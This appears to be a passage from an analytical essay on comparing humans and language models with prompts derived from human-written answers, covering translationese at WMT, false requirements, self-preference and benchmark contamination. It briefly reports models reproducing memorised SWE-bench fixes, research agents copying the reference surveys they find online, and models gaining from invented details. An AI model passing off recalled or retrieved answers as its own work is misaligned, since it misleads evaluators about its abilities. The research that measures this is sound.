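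Graham and colleagues found the same pattern across all the systems in the 2017 and 2018 contests. The average advantage of reversed inputs ranged from 1.65 points for Russian-to-English translation to 18.04 for English-to-Latvian. Each rater received nearly equal shares of original and reversed sentences, so differences between raters can't explain the advantage. But the two sets of sentences came from different articles, so differences in topic could explain some of it.

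Reversed inputs change the ranking only if they raise some systems' scores more than others'. Zhang and Toral compared the official rankings with rankings on original inputs only, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For German to English in 2017, τ was only 0.345. But most of the systems that changed places had not been significantly different, and when Zhang and Toral counted statistically tied systems as sharing a rank, τ rose to 0.939. One Chinese-to-English system in 2018 came ninth on original inputs and first on reversed ones, but it was statistically tied with the leading systems on both.

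Graham and colleagues also found that the gap between any two systems in human ratings was usually similar on both halves. Reversed items therefore distorted the comparison between human and machine more than they distorted human judgements of which machine was better. BLEU rankings were much less stable between the halves. In the worst case, Turkish to English in 2018, the correlation between systems' BLEU scores on the two halves was 0.106.

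### How a small sample produces a tie

Graham and colleagues accept that reversed items distort results and recommend leaving them out. They mainly object that neither the original parity study nor the reanalyses considered statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists. Under Hassan and colleagues' definition, a machine reaches parity when a study finds no difference, and a study with few sentences will often miss a difference that exists.

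Suppose human translations are better, so that a randomly chosen machine score beats a randomly chosen human score 44% of the time instead of 50%. In the parity data, that share was about 45% for Combo-6. WMT's significance test, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, in effect checks whether the observed share is too far from 50% to be due to chance. With n translations on each side, the observed share varies around the true one with a standard error of roughly 1/√(6n).

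For n = 55, the standard error is 1/√330, or 5.5 percentage points. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50% to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study detects the human lead only if the machine's observed share is 39.2% or less. The true share of 44% is 4.8 points, or 0.87 standard errors, above this cutoff. The observed share would fall at least that far below the true share about 19% of the time, so the study would miss the human lead about four times out of five.

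| Translations on each side | Standard error | Share needed for significance | Chance of detecting the human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5.5 points | 39.2% or less | 19% |
| 92 | 4.3 points | 41.7% or less | 29% |
| 385 | 2.1 points | 45.9% or less | 82% |

Graham and colleagues' own figures are 18.8% for 55 translations and 82.4% for 385. The 55 is the number of documents in an earlier study by Läubli and two co-authors, and 92 is the number of original Chinese sentences behind the main parity result. Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 assessments per system, but most of these were repeated ratings of the same sentences. Repetition makes each sentence's score more precise but doesn't show how the system does on other sentences.

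Low power can't fully explain the 2018 result, because the two averages were only half a point apart. A larger sample with the same mixture of inputs might well have ended in a tie too. The sample was small, though, so the split by original language rests on about 90 sentences per half. Toral and colleagues' result for translated Chinese has a similar weakness, since it comes from 204 sentences in eight articles. They did not detect a difference between human and machine there, but this doesn't show that the two were equally good.

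Graham and colleagues repeated the evaluation using only text originally written in Chinese. Crowd workers rated about 900 sentences from each source, in the order they appeared in the article. The human translations averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 averaged 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also rated about 110 whole articles from each source. The averages were 78.9 and 76.0, which was not a significant difference, although the gap was slightly larger than for sentences after adjusting for how strict each rater was. Under the 2018 definition, Combo-6 would have reached parity on articles but not on sentences.

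### Systems trained on back-translated text

Back-translation gives a system training pairs with an artificial source and an original target, the same structure as a reversed test item. Systems trained this way might therefore have an advantage on reversed items, and BLEU scores seem to confirm this. Edunov and colleagues compared systems with and without back-translation in four translation directions. Back-translation raised BLEU by 5.7 to 10.1 points on reversed inputs, while its effect on original inputs ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6.

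The human ratings do not fit this explanation. Professional translators preferred the back-translation systems in all four directions, on both original and reversed inputs. When Edunov and colleagues replaced original inputs with versions derived from the reference, systems with and without back-translation improved by similar amounts, so familiarity with translated input was not the cause.

Edunov and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the references. The reference for a reversed item is a sentence that a journalist wrote in the target language, while the reference for an original input is a translation and has the features of translationese. Back-translation teaches a system to write more like a native author, which increases its overlap with the reference only when a native author wrote the reference.

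Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, found much the same for French to English. On six years of WMT test sets, back-translation lowered BLEU on original French every year and raised it on translated French every year. But four native English speakers judged the output of systems trained with back-translation more fluent on both. The output was slightly more accurate on translated French and no more accurate on original French. Bogoychev and Sennrich also note that the articles originally in French covered subjects such as local elections in Quebec, while those originally in English were mostly about American or international news. Training on back-translated English news therefore also prepared a system for the subjects in the translated French half of the test sets.

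A similar mismatch could occur with language models trained on instruction backtranslation, whose training prompts resemble the derived prompts in a benchmark. The translation results are a reason to test for such an advantage, but they don't show that it exists. An automatic score suggested that the benefit was limited to reversed items, but human judges found it on both kinds of item.

### WMT's rules since 2019

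In 2018, an English-to-Czech system significantly outperformed the human reference at WMT. In 2019, WMT began using only texts originally written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues report that under these conditions, the human translation was significantly better than the same system's output. Because WMT changed the texts and the rating method together, the change in texts alone may not explain the reversal.

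The rule was still in place in 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) state in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they used only texts originally written in the source language, to avoid translationese. The organisers also made the test harder for news, speech and social media by using a model to predict which texts would be difficult to translate and keeping the hardest.

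Even so, the human reference was among the statistically tied winners in only 6 of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in 14. The reanalyses of 2018 to 2020 refuted a claim about one system, but they do not show that people still translate better than machines. By 2025, machines often won on natural inputs.

WMT (2026) listed 23 language pairs for its 2026 contest, none of them in both directions, so the original saving from using each translation twice no longer applies. However, the plans introduced a different dependence between human and machine translation, because WMT encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine output. Many language pairs were to have no human reference. A corrected machine translation can be an excellent grading key, but it is not an independent sample of what a person would have written.

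### What carries over to summarised prompts

The translation results show that an input written by someone who has seen the answer can help a machine much more than it helps a person. Having people answer the same prompts does not remove this bias, so a comparison of people and models on derived prompts may give a different result from one on natural requests, even if the procedure is fair.

The parity data also include ratings of the original text. For the 89 reversed sentences, WMT's English reference was what the journalist had written, and the crowd workers rated it as if it were another translation. It averaged 63.0, against 70.0 for the new human translations and 73.8 for Combo-6. The workers were judging how accurately the English conveyed the Chinese, so any detail that the Chinese translator had changed counted against the journalist. Similarly, if a prompt summarising the cellar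 post got the cause of the damp wrong, a judge who checked the post against it would mark the homeowner down for the summariser's mistake.

The size of the effect does not carry over to prompts derived from answers, and its direction might not either. A translator has to keep nearly all of the content. If someone translated the cellar post into Chinese, the £4,000 quote, the foil test and the 55% humidity setting would all remain, and a system would only have to translate them back into English. The one-sentence summary omits all three, so a model has to supply its own details. This makes the homeowner's experience harder to match, but also lets the model write whatever it writes best. Translation experiments can't show which of these two effects matters more, because their inputs never lose that much content.

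WMT's remedy is also harder to copy. Chinese newspapers publish new sentences every day, and any of them can serve as a natural input for a Chinese-to-English system. But most stories and blog posts were not written in response to a request, so they have no original prompt to use.

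## What summarising an answer loses and invents

A derived prompt can distort a comparison even when it reveals nothing about the solution. The prompt writer has to compress a finished text into a request and guess the author's reasons for writing it that way. Compressing the text loses information, and a wrong guess adds requirements the author never had.

### What the prompt writer leaves out

Suppose the homeowner wrote her cellar post for a street newsletter. Two neighbours had received the same £4,000 quote, and she wanted to reach them before they paid. The editor had room for 300 words. The homeowner left out gutters and drains because the council had just repaired them along the whole street, and she didn't name the contractor because she wanted to avoid a quarrel. The post and these details are invented, but most writing has some circumstances like these behind it.

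None of this history is in the post, so even the detailed outline lacks it. A model given the topic prompt has to write for anyone with a damp cellar, and will probably mention gutters. A stranger looking for general advice might prefer the model's post, but hers would be more useful to the neighbours. The result therefore depends on which readers the evaluators recruit, and the prompt doesn't specify who they should be.

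Prompt writers also leave out things that are in the answer. *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to write instructions for 15,000 passages from the web and Wikipedia. In one passage, the author says they love pizza rolls, recommends mixing them into macaroni and cheese, and predicts an early death from a heart attack or mouth burns. GPT-3 wrote the instruction "Describe your favorite snack food." This keeps the topic but leaves out the humour, so three serious sentences about almonds would be a good response.

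One way to measure the loss is to hide a human-written request and ask a model to reconstruct it from the answer. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025) did this in *MURI* to choose a prompt writer for their own dataset, using Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions and answers. The best of the five models they tried, Mixtral-8×7B, produced instructions with a BLEU score of only 14.4 out of 100, meaning they shared few word sequences with the originals. Yet a judge model rated 69.7% of the reconstructions at least as good as the original instruction.

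A model can evidently write a plausible instruction without recovering the one a person wrote. But BLEU can't distinguish a paraphrase from a different request, so the low score doesn't show how often the model's instruction left out a purpose or a constraint. Measuring that would mean listing the requirements in each original instruction and checking which ones are in the model's version. No published study appears to have done this.

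### Accidents that become requirements

Some features of a text serve its author's purpose, while others just happened. A prompt writer sees only the result and can easily turn an accident into a demand, which is a false requirement. An invented requirement is a demand that the reference answer does not meet. Both could appear in a prompt derived from the cellar post:

| Requirement in the prompt | Where it came from | Effect |
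|---|---|---|
| Write exactly 300 words | The space in the newsletter | A better post of 400 words fails |
| Tell the story before giving the cause | The order in which things happened to her | A post that opens with the cause fails |
| Test the wall with kitchen foil | What she had in the drawer | A post that uses clear plastic fails |
| End with a joke about plum jam | What survived in the cellar | A post that ends with a checklist fails |
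| Explain the health risks of mould | The prompt writer's idea of a good advice post | The homeowner's own post fails |

If judges check whether answers comply with the prompt, features of the reference answer that were mistaken for requirements favour that answer, because it meets them automatically. Requirements invented in the summary favour the model instead, because it has read the prompt and the homeowner who wrote the reference answer never did.

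Some pipelines produce false requirements by design. *Suri* prompted GPT-4-turbo to assume that the author had followed detailed instructions and to infer them. The constraints had to follow the order of the text and include specific elements from it, such as an impressionist painting with a leopard. The researchers also cut their source texts to between 2,048 and 5,024 words, so a text may stop where they cut it and not where its author ended it. Köksal and colleagues added the passage's length to 30% of their *LongForm* instructions, with phrases such as "Respond in D words", where D is a number.

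A prompt can also turn what was implicit in the original into an explicit instruction. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, used a model to turn each human story into a prompt that kept its main characters, setting and "thematic direction". The AI stories then stated their themes more openly than the human ones, with narrators commenting on the theme in 77% of the AI stories, averaged over five models, and 52% of the human stories. The prompts may have contributed to this difference by stating a theme that the original author may never have put into words, but models may well also be more inclined to explain themselves. Separating these explanations would require a second set of AI stories, written from prompts that leave out the theme.

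Invented requirements are easier to count because one can check whether the original text meets them. Three annotators did this for 30 pairs of instructions and texts from *Suri* and found that, on average, the texts fully satisfied about 87% of the constraints and partly satisfied the rest. Each instruction has about ten constraints. If each constraint had an independent 87% chance of being fully satisfied, the original text would fully satisfy all ten only about 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). A judge who checked the human texts against their own prompts would then find some fault with most of them.

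*MURI* translates a text into English, has a model write an instruction for it, and translates the instruction back, keeping the original text as the answer. Native speakers of 13 languages each rated how well the instruction matched the text in 100 pairs. The average match was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Korean was lowest at 0.55. Translation can't explain all of the mismatch, because English scored only 0.74 even though its instructions got full marks for correctness. In one Dutch pair, the instruction asks how to celebrate a birthday with a product called TimeTools, but the text doesn't explain how.

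These results look worse than those for *LongForm*, where crowd workers judged 97 of 100 instructions relevant to their texts. But the workers only had to decide whether an instruction was relevant, and they saw the instructions without the added length requirements. "Describe your favorite snack food" would presumably have passed. None of the three checks tested whether the text's author was trying to do what the instruction describes.

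### Many good answers to one prompt

Even a prompt with no false or invented requirements usually has many good answers, of which the reference answer is only one. This one-to-many problem is milder in translation, where the good translations of a sentence at least share a meaning. Two good posts about damp cellars might have only their topic in common.

Suppose anyone writing from the topic prompt must choose a cause, a test, a remedy, an opening and an ending, with four sensible options for each. That allows 4⁵ = 1,024 different posts. A writer choosing at random would match the homeowner on an average of 1.25 of the five choices, and on all five only once in 1,024 attempts. So how far a model's post is from hers is a very poor measure of its quality, which is a further problem if the reference answer is also the grading key.

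A more detailed prompt reduces the number of acceptable answers. The outline of the cellar post settles all five choices, so any two posts written from it would be easy to compare. But it does so by revealing the cause and requiring the foil and the jam. A prompt writer who has only the post can't avoid this trade-off, because the post lacks the information that would narrow the choices naturally, such as the neighbours and their quote.

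In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) compared two sets of answers to the same derived prompts. They had a model derive an instruction from each of 10,000 web documents, then had Llama-2-70B-chat answer the instructions. They compared the documents with the model's answers using MAUVE, a statistic between 0 and 1 that is higher when two collections of text are more alike. The documents and the model's answers scored 0.034, while two separate samples of the model's answers scored 0.960.

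Different choices of content are only part of this gap. MAUVE also responds to style and format, and web documents contain clutter that an assistant's answers don't. Because MAUVE compares whole collections, it can't show whether either answer to a particular prompt was better. It does show that web texts and a model's answers are very different, even when a prompt supposedly connects them.

### Details the model cannot have

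Given the one-sentence summary of the cellar post, the model has to write a post as a homeowner who found out why her cellar was damp. It has no such experience, so it can invent a price quote and a test, or it can stay general and write that waterproofing is often expensive. In a conversation it could also ask the user what happened, or leave a blank for the price. Evaluations that collect a single finished text leave little room for either.

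Köksal and colleagues asked a model trained on the *LongForm* data for a blog post on the benefits of meditation, making the request in four languages. In English, German and Spanish, the model wrote about relaxation and concentration in general terms. In French, it wrote as a 27-year-old doctor who had discovered that meditation could save them. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and these are single outputs, so they don't show how often current models write as an invented person. But training pairs such as the pizza-roll post may encourage this, because they teach a model to answer a general instruction with someone's personal experience.

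Invention is part of writing a short story, but in an advice post an invented detail, such as a foil test that never took place, is false evidence. Readers who can't check it may still find the post more convincing, in which case the model benefits from making things up. If the evaluators forbid invention, the model has to write in general terms and may seem bland beside a real person's account. Whether or not invention is allowed, the evaluation doesn't show how well the model would write for a homeowner who supplied her own details, which is how someone would normally use it for this purpose.

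Reported facts cause a similar problem, but a model can sometimes look them up. One *LongForm* instruction asks what Disney's streaming service means for Netflix. The original article relies on a survey of 2,893 American adults, in which 19% of Netflix subscribers said they would cancel if they lost access to Disney's films. A model with web search might find that survey, but it could find the homeowner's foil test only in her post.

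The *MURI* raters assessed a similar problem when they scored whether an instruction could be answered adequately without outside context. The average was 0.80, and Swedish was lowest at 0.64. That score covers every kind of missing context, including documents that an instruction mentions but doesn't supply. No one appears to have measured how often derived prompts call for experience the model lacks, or how judges react when the model invents that experience.

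### When the prompt writer is a model

A human prompt writer can cause all of these problems. Using a model adds others, because one model may write every prompt in a benchmark with the same habits.

Model-written prompts tend to resemble each other. Nguyen and colleagues counted the distinct three-word sequences in equal-sized sets of instructions. Their derived instructions were more varied than several other machine-made sets, but less varied than requests that people had typed into ChatGPT. They also had one model answer each set, then trained a second model on the results. The human requests worked better, partly because they were longer, but they kept an advantage when shortened to the same average length as the derived ones. Changing the instructions given to the model that writes the prompts may not help much. Köksal and colleagues tried different templates for *MURI* and got similar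 instructions.

A model may also write prompts that suit it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models generate texts for a translation test and also judge the translations. Each model ranked itself first, which contradicted the ranking the other models agreed on. Part of this advantage came from the judging, and part came from the test texts. Each model wrote in its own uniform style, even when the researchers controlled for diversity, and this favoured it in the test. More varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) also finds that models have an advantage on benchmarks they generate, and attributes it to several factors.

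In these experiments, models generated the test items themselves. The bias may be weaker for derived prompts, because each starts from a human text, which should add variety. But it could affect any study that uses the same model to write the prompts and to respond to them. In the kitsch study by Klinge and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o wrote both the premises and the new stories. If its premises suited its own way of writing, it would have had an advantage in the comparison with the human authors.

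### Valid questions that are easier to answer

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested what changes when a model replaces a human question writer. They chose two reading-comprehension datasets with questions that people had written about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions under the same guidelines. Because the people and the model both worked from the passages, the comparison measures the effect of changing the writer but not the effect of deriving questions from a passage.

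Human-written questions could be quite inventive. One CondaQA passage mentions a college song that is "rarely heard today". The question is whether the composer's estate would be earning noticeable royalties now if he had copyrighted the song. To see that the answer is no, the reader has to connect royalties with how often people perform a song.

Most of the questions GPT-4-Turbo generated were valid, after several rounds of revising its instructions. In samples of about 100, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human and generated questions without knowing which was which, and showed no clear preference. They chose the generated question 11 times and the human one 10 times for CondaQA, and 8 times and 6 times for DROP. The remaining comparisons were ties.

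Gill and colleagues then gave valid questions from both sources to five models. The CondaQA figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
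| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. The researchers could not have predicted this from the questions' validity, which suggests that a team inspecting its own derived prompts could miss the problem too.

The size of the DROP gap is less certain, because the human questions that Gill and colleagues had to use came from an unusually hard subset. On 1,000 questions from the original test set, GPT-4o scored 83.1, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The writers of DROP's original questions also had to produce questions that an older model got wrong, a condition Gill and colleagues did not impose on GPT-4-Turbo. Some of the difficulty therefore came from this selection, and human authorship may explain less of it than it appears to in the table.

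The ranking of the models stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o moved from last to first. The generated CondaQA set has only 59 questions, and the top four models' scores differ by at most three questions, so their order could easily change in another sample.

These results also give a rough check on whether a model writes prompts that favour its own family. On CondaQA, the three OpenAI models gained 9.3 points on average from the switch to generated questions, compared with 3.0 for the other two models. On DROP, the two groups gained 20.7 and 21.0 points. GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained less than the other OpenAI models on CondaQA. Gill and colleagues conclude that self-bias doesn't explain why the generated questions were easier. The samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage, but the results don't show the consistent favouritism that Xu and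 colleagues found.

### Filters and rewritten answers

Gill and colleagues say their detailed instructions and checks may have made the questions more valid but easier. GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight candidates per passage, and further model calls checked them until one passed. People then answered the questions that passed, and the researchers kept a question only if at least two of three people agreed on the answer. This removes ambiguous questions, but probably some hard ones too.

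Filters can also remove whole types of request. Köksal and colleagues dropped every *MURI* pair whose instruction contained the word "summarize" or "translate", because many of these referred to documents that weren't there. This makes sense for the data, but summarising and translating are common reasons to use a model. For *LongForm*, they grouped web texts by similarity and kept the text closest to the centre of each group. This increases the range of subjects but favours the most typical text on each. When an evaluation compares people with models, filters of this kind tend to keep the human texts that are easiest to describe in a prompt.

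Nguyen and colleagues also changed the answers. They kept only the pairs that a model scored 5 out of 5, then had Llama-2-70B-chat rewrite each web document to suit its instruction better. A model trained on the filtered documents beat an older OpenAI model in 87.4% of comparisons, and rewriting the documents raised this to 91.7%. The rewritten texts still contained information from the web, and training on them worked better than training on answers that Llama-2-70B-chat wrote without seeing the documents.

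In a test that compares people with models, rewriting the human text would remove the person's own answer from the comparison. Rewriting raised the texts' MAUVE similarity to the model's answers from 0.034 to 0.340, and reduced the average number of topics and intentions that an automatic tagger found in each text from 8.3 to 6.6. A rewritten cellar post might match its prompt perfectly and still contain the correct diagnosis, but judges would no longer be comparing the model with the homeowner. If a human text and its derived prompt don't match, an evaluator who wants to keep the comparison has to change the prompt or discard the pair.

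## References that models have already seen

The problems so far arise even if the prompt is the model's only source of information about the reference answer. Training data is often another source, because prompt writers mostly start from published texts, which developers also use to train models. Contamination, the presence of a test item or its reference answer in a model's training data, can let the model repeat an answer instead of working one out.

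Deriving the prompt makes contamination harder to notice. With an ordinary benchmark, an evaluator can search for the questions. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for the prompts of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and found every one at least 43 times. The same search finds nothing for a derived prompt, because the prompt is new. The cellar prompts would pass any check for copied text, even if the post had been online for years and reprinted on other sites.

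The reference answer can reach the model's output by three routes. The model may have memorised it during training. The training data may contain a close paraphrase of the test item's request and answer. Or an agent with web access may find the reference during the test, which is not strictly contamination but can have the same effect.

### Descriptions as cues for recall

Language models learn to continue text, so the obvious way to extract a memorised passage is to supply the words that come before it. A derived prompt supplies a description instead, which is sometimes enough in coding. In an example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and a fragment of its bug description, about a function that shouldn't query the database when the username is None. The model named the right file and function and wrote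 the exact condition that the developers had added. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of another task's description and patch from the ID alone.

These examples show that such recall happens, but they don't measure how often. GPT-5, which had access to the reference patch, elicited them by questioning three models for up to 15 turns per task, and OpenAI published a few of the strongest results. A task ID is also a better cue than anything in a derived prompt, because the ID and the patch appear together in copies of the benchmark.

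Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model a task ID and revealed the issue description piece by piece, from general to specific, without showing any code. Human experts checked each reply for details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. For every model, they found such details in more than 65% of tasks, and part of the actual patch or its tests in more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file, which a programmer who knows the project could often do too.

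Recall is probably less common with short prompts for creative writing. The nineteen-word premise in the study of kitsch would fit countless stories, whereas a bug may have only a few sensible fixes. In the published example, GPT-4o's story was clearly not a copy of the original. A long summary of a famous novel, with the characters' names and the events in order, would be a much stronger cue for recall.

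Detailed prompts also make it harder to detect when a model is recalling a reference it has already seen. If a model given only the topic of the cellar post wrote about kitchen foil, a £4,000 quote and plum jam, it would almost certainly have seen the post. The detailed outline contains all three, so a model given that outline could write about them whether or not it had seen the post.

### Two tests for memorised code

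Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models tasks that should be difficult without prior exposure. In the first, the model sees the project's name and the issue description and has to name a file that the developers changed. It can't see the code or a list of files. In the second, it sees the issue and the file, but with the functions that the fix changed cut out. It knows their names but not their inputs or documentation, and has to write them in full. The score is the percentage of five-token sequences in the model's version that also appear in the developers' fixed version. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

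The table gives the results for the model with the highest score on each test.

| Source of the tasks | Correct file, o3 | Correct file when the issue gives no path, o3 | Overlap with the fixed functions, Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

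The file percentages come from the study's charts. Its text gives slightly different ranges for the last two groups.

Knowing where Django keeps its login code is a useful skill, so a high score on the first test is not in itself evidence of memorised answers. The drop from 76% to 59% within the same projects is more suspicious, because general familiarity with a project should help with old and new issues alike. The drop could also have other causes, since people had screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, and some newer issues may concern files that did not exist when the developers trained the model.

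In the second test, most of the functions existed before the fix, so a model could score well by remembering the old, faulty version. Liang and colleagues therefore measured how much the models' output overlapped with each version. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the fixed version, but only by a few percentage points. On the newer issues, most models' output was closer to the faulty version. So the models had probably memorised some of the fixes, but much of the 34.9% may come from memory of the surrounding project.

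The two tests sometimes give different results. OpenAI's o3-mini named the right file for 68% of the Verified tasks, but its functions had only 3.6% overlap with the fixed ones.

In a further experiment, the models saw only the code immediately before each change and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues ran this experiment only on Verified, so there is no figure for how often a model might correctly guess short changes in unfamiliar code.

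### How much familiarity adds to the score

None of these tests measures how much memory raises a benchmark score. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this by disguising the projects while keeping the bugs and the tests that check the fixes. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, changed the order of code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. For instance, Django's "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite". The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

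| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination.

Rewording alone hardly changed the scores here. This matters for derived prompts because they present old content in new wording. The new wording therefore does little to protect the evaluation if the model remembers the reference answer.

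The disguise might also have made the tasks harder for anyone, since "LedgerSuite" is a confusing name for a set of database queries. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 issues posted after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified fell by about a quarter, and a similar fall here would have meant only four or five fewer solutions. The drop on Verified also reflects both memory of particular fixes and familiarity with the projects' names, and that familiarity would help a developer with a new Django bug too.

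### Why scores fall on fresh tasks

A simpler approach is to test models on new items. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents SWE-bench-Live, a set of 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, built from issues dated January 2024 to April 2025. The best combination of agent and model, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings.

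Contamination may explain part of this 24-point gap, but the two sets differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues built their set automatically, without the human screening behind Verified, so more of its tasks may be impossible to solve from the description. Epoch AI describes Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects, and larger fixes are much harder. On SWE-bench-Live, the agent solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed at least three files or more than 100 lines.

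The dates don't clearly suggest contamination either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included some of the 2024 issues. If exposure to an issue and its fix made a large difference, the success rate should have been higher on the earliest tasks, but it was fairly stable from quarter to quarter. This is weak evidence, because a fix that appeared once on GitHub is less likely to be memorised than one from a widely copied benchmark.

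Zhang and colleagues also compared new tasks from projects in the original SWE-bench with tasks from other projects. The agent solved 22.96% of the first group and 18.89% of the second. They interpret this as overfitting to the familiar projects, which were larger and should have been harder. But only 216 tasks came from familiar projects, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points and could be due to chance. Even on new tasks from these projects, the agent scored 20 points lower than on Verified.

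### Paraphrases in the training data

A model can have an advantage on a test item without having seen its exact text. Developers often train coding models on problems and solutions written by another model, and some of these resemble benchmark items. When Matton and colleagues trained a model on one such dataset, *evol-instruct*, its success rate on HumanEval rose from 52% to 66%. For almost every HumanEval problem, they found a problem in the dataset with the same meaning.

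Similar prompts don't always produce such a gain. MBPP, another set of Python exercises, asks for a function to find the perimeter of a square, and *evol-instruct* contains nearly the same request, but training on *evol-instruct* raised the MBPP score by only one point. An evaluator who finds a near-duplicate still has to measure whether it raised the score.

Instruction backtranslation can create the same problem for derived prompts, probably more directly. Suppose a developer trains a model on the cellar post paired with a derived instruction, and an evaluator later derives another prompt from the same post. The two prompts may share no long phrase, but the model has already been trained to write this exact post in response to a very similar request. This could happen with many published texts, given that Patel and colleagues' dataset contains more than a billion prompt-answer pairs.

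### Agents that find the reference

A model with web access doesn't need to have memorised anything. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, tested 11 systems that write surveys of academic literature. They gave each system the topics of 100 published surveys and compared its output with the originals. They then checked all 1,062 outputs for leakage in two stages:

1. A program searched each output's text and reference list for the title of the original survey, ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters.
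2. A person read every output that the program had flagged. It counted as leaked only if a substantial part of its content clearly came from the original survey.

| Type of system | Outputs | Leaked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models without search | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Specialised survey-writing systems | 665 | 46 | 6.9% |
| Deep research agents, which search the web over many steps | 197 | 93 | 47.2% |

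Of the two deep research agents, Google's Gemini agent had a leakage rate of 85.9% and Alibaba's Qwen agent had a rate of 8.2%. Some of that gap could come from how they cite sources, because the audit's first stage can only catch outputs that mention the original survey's title. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit misses paraphrased material without the title, and material from other surveys on the same topic.

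Removing the leaked outputs barely changed the deep research agents' scores. One measure of similarity to the human survey, which matches each section to at most one of its sections and penalises repetition, fell from 0.15 to 0.14. Another, based on each section's closest match, rose from 0.32 to 0.35. The average quality rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.43 to 3.40.

These changes are weak evidence of how much leakage helped. Removing the leaked outputs left 90 from Qwen and only 14 from Gemini, so the similarity scores before and after cover different mixtures of the two agents. The 3.40 rating matches the simple average of the two agents' ratings, which gives Gemini's 14 surveys as much weight as Qwen's 90. Weighted by the number of surveys, the average would be about 3.22, mainly because most of the surveys from Gemini, the higher-rated agent, had been removed. Gemini's own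 rating fell only from 3.71 to 3.66, and Qwen's did not change. A better test would run the same agent on the same topics twice, once with the original survey blocked.

A user would often want an agent to find an existing survey. Someone with a damp cellar would be happy if an assistant found the homeowner's post and passed on her advice. Finding existing work becomes a problem when the evaluation is supposed to show that the agent can produce such work itself.

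### An instruction to ignore prior knowledge

In *PaperOrchestra*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent recall with an instruction. To test PaperOrchestra, a Google system that writes research papers, they took 200 papers from two 2025 conferences and had a model turn each one into a summary of the idea and a log of the experiments. PaperOrchestra and two other AI systems then wrote papers from these materials. The researchers told every system to write as if it had no prior knowledge of the topic, to use only the materials provided, and not to recall or reconstruct any published paper.

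No model can literally follow an instruction to avoid using what it learned in training, because that includes its command of English and of the field's terms. More importantly, the output doesn't show whether the model complied. A sentence that resembles the published paper could come from memory, from the summary or from ordinary reasoning about the results. Asking the model wouldn't settle this, since it may be unable to reliably identify the source of its words.

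The materials also contain enough cues for a model that has memorised a paper to identify it. Song and colleagues removed titles, authors and citations, but one of their sample summaries still includes the method's published name, TSAM, and the log contains the full tables of results.

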